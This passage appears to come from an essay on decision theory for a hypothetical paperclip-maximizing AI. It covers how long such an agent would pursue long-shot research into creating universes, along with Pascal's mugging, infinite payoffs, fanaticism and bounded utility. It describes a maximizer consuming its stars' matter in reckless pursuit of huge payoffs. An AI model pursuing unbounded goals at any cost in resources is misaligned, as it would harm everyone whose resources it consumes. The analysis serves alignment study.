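Each failed experiment should make the agent less confident that the next will succeed. Suppose it has 10²² stars and each research program uses up one. The first program has a 10⁻³⁰ chance of success, and success would bring 10⁴⁰ times as many paperclips as all its stars could supply. The agent stops when it expects fewer paperclips from the next program than from the star that program would use up.

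| Chance that the *n*th program succeeds | Programs before the agent stops | Share of its matter |
|---|---|---|
| Halves after each failure | 107 | One part in 10²⁰ |
| Falls as 1/n² | 10¹⁶ | One millionth |
| Falls as 1/n^1.5 | About 2 × 10²¹ | About 22 percent |

If the payoff were 10⁶⁰ times its ordinary output, the agent in the first row would run 173 programs, and the agent in the second row would use up all its matter before reaching its stopping point. For any fixed payoff, the search ends quickly if failures are informative enough.

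But the agent might learn nothing from some failures. *From Black Holes to Baby Universes* leaves open whether anyone could detect that a new universe had formed. If the agent couldn't, repeated attempts would not change its confidence in a method. It might then repeat the method until it ran out of matter, which would be more like manufacturing than research.

The agent could also replace each failed idea with a less likely one that promised more. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, replies to Bostrom that confidence in a promise should fall as the promised amount rises. If it fell at least in proportion, the larger payoff would bring no advantage. But an agent like AIXI judges hypotheses by the length of their programs, so its confidence can fall much more slowly than the payoff rises. The number 10^(10^100) takes 11 characters to write, or 88 bits. Adding it to a hypothesis lowers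 the probability by a factor of about 3 × 10²⁶, while the payoff becomes a number with more than 10¹⁰⁰ digits.

Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* credits the economist Robin Hanson with a "leverage penalty", which assigns a hypothesis a lower probability the more influence it would give the agent. Yudkowsky objected that this could penalize hypotheses probable enough to take seriously. For example, a strict penalty would make it almost impossible for a maximizer on one small planet to believe that it could decide what happens to 10²² stars, even with good evidence from astronomy.

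### Infinite payoffs

Some payoffs might be infinite. Reducing Suffering's *Lab Universes Creating Infinite Suffering* quotes Linde as writing that a milligram of matter in the right state might produce "not one universe but infinitely many". If an action has any chance above zero of producing infinitely many paperclips, its expected number of paperclips is infinite. An agent that stops research and makes ordinary paperclips still has some tiny chance of creating such a universe by accident. By this arithmetic, all its options are equally good, and its goal no longer gives it a reason to do research or anything else.

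Even finite payoffs can cause this problem. The St Petersburg gamble pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Every payoff is finite, but each adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. According to a theorem quoted in *Comments on Pascal's Mugging*, an agent that considers every computable hypothesis and has a computable utility function has well-defined expected utilities only if that function is bounded. A paperclip maximizer of this kind with an unbounded utility function might therefore have no best action.

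Beckstead and Thomas argue that some chances of an infinite payoff are better than others. An option seems clearly better than another if it gives the infinite payoff whenever the other does, and sometimes when the other doesn't. But a reckless agent that accepts this will care more about raising the chance of an infinite payoff than about anything else. They illustrate this with a civilization that has reached the limits of technology and is very confident, but not certain, that infinite payoffs are impossible. It can build a utopia or research ways to get an infinite payoff. It would probably spend nearly all its resources on the research and continue until it was certain of failure, which might never happen.

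A maximizer with the same preference would behave the same way. If its confidence began at 10⁻³⁰ and halved after each failure, it would be about 10⁻³³¹ after a thousand failures, and the agent would continue. Its behavior might look normal for a long time, because gathering matter and learning physics would help with both ordinary paperclips and infinite ones. The difference would appear when an ordinary maximizer began turning its laboratories into paperclips.

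### Goals with an upper limit

Designers could try to prevent this by putting an upper limit on the agent's utility. A simple example is

utility = N / (N + S)

where *N* is the number of paperclips and *S* is a constant. However many paperclips there are, the utility never reaches 1.

Suppose *S* equals the number of paperclips that the agent's 10²² stars could supply. Converting all those stars into paperclips brings its utility to 0.5, so new universes can add at most another 0.5. A 10⁻³⁰ chance of that gain is worth about 2 × 10⁻⁸ of a star, or a quarter of the Moon's mass. This agent might still do some research on new universes, but it would not give up its stars for that research.

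If the limit is low compared with what the agent can make, checking its existing paperclips becomes more valuable than making new ones. Suppose *S* is one star's worth of paperclips and the agent has converted half its stars. Converting the rest would raise its utility by about 10⁻²². If there is a one in a billion chance that a hidden fault has ruined every paperclip so far, finding and correcting the fault could be worth about ten trillion times as much. Beckstead and Thomas describe a similar case, in which the historians of a utopia can't rule out that some past generation falsified the records to make its history look happy. With a bounded utility, a small benefit that matters only if the past was terrible can outweigh a larger benefit to everyone alive.

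A limit can also give the agent reason to investigate things it can't affect. Wilkinson revives an old objection that, on some theories, what people should do now depends on what happened in ancient Egypt. The maximizer has a similar problem if *N* includes paperclips made by other civilizations. Suppose *S* is again the output of all its stars, and the maximizer must choose between producing *S* for certain and taking a 40 percent chance of producing four times *S*. It prefers the certain output if no other paperclips exist, but prefers the gamble if distant civilizations have already made 100 times *S*. This gives it a reason to search distant galaxies for paperclips, which a linear maximizer would not have.

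Some philosophers look for a position between fanaticism and its rejection. According to *Summary*, an outline of Tarsney's paper *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, he suggests that skeptics adopt incomplete preferences, which in some cases rank neither option above the other. Such preferences would allow the agent to continue its research or stop.

Bounded utility also works less well if the agent is unsure what its goal is. Suppose it thinks its goal is almost certainly bounded, but gives a one in a million chance to an unbounded reading. Beckstead and Thomas show that if it treats this like any other uncertainty, its overall utility is a weighted sum of the two:

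overall utility = 0.999999 × bounded utility + 0.000001 × unbounded utility

The weights also depend on how the agent compares units of the two utilities. The second term has no upper limit, so the sum has none either, and the agent is reckless after all. It could avoid this by acting only on the reading it considers most likely, a rule some philosophers defend for moral uncertainty. But it would then ignore even a 49 percent chance that it had misunderstood its goal.
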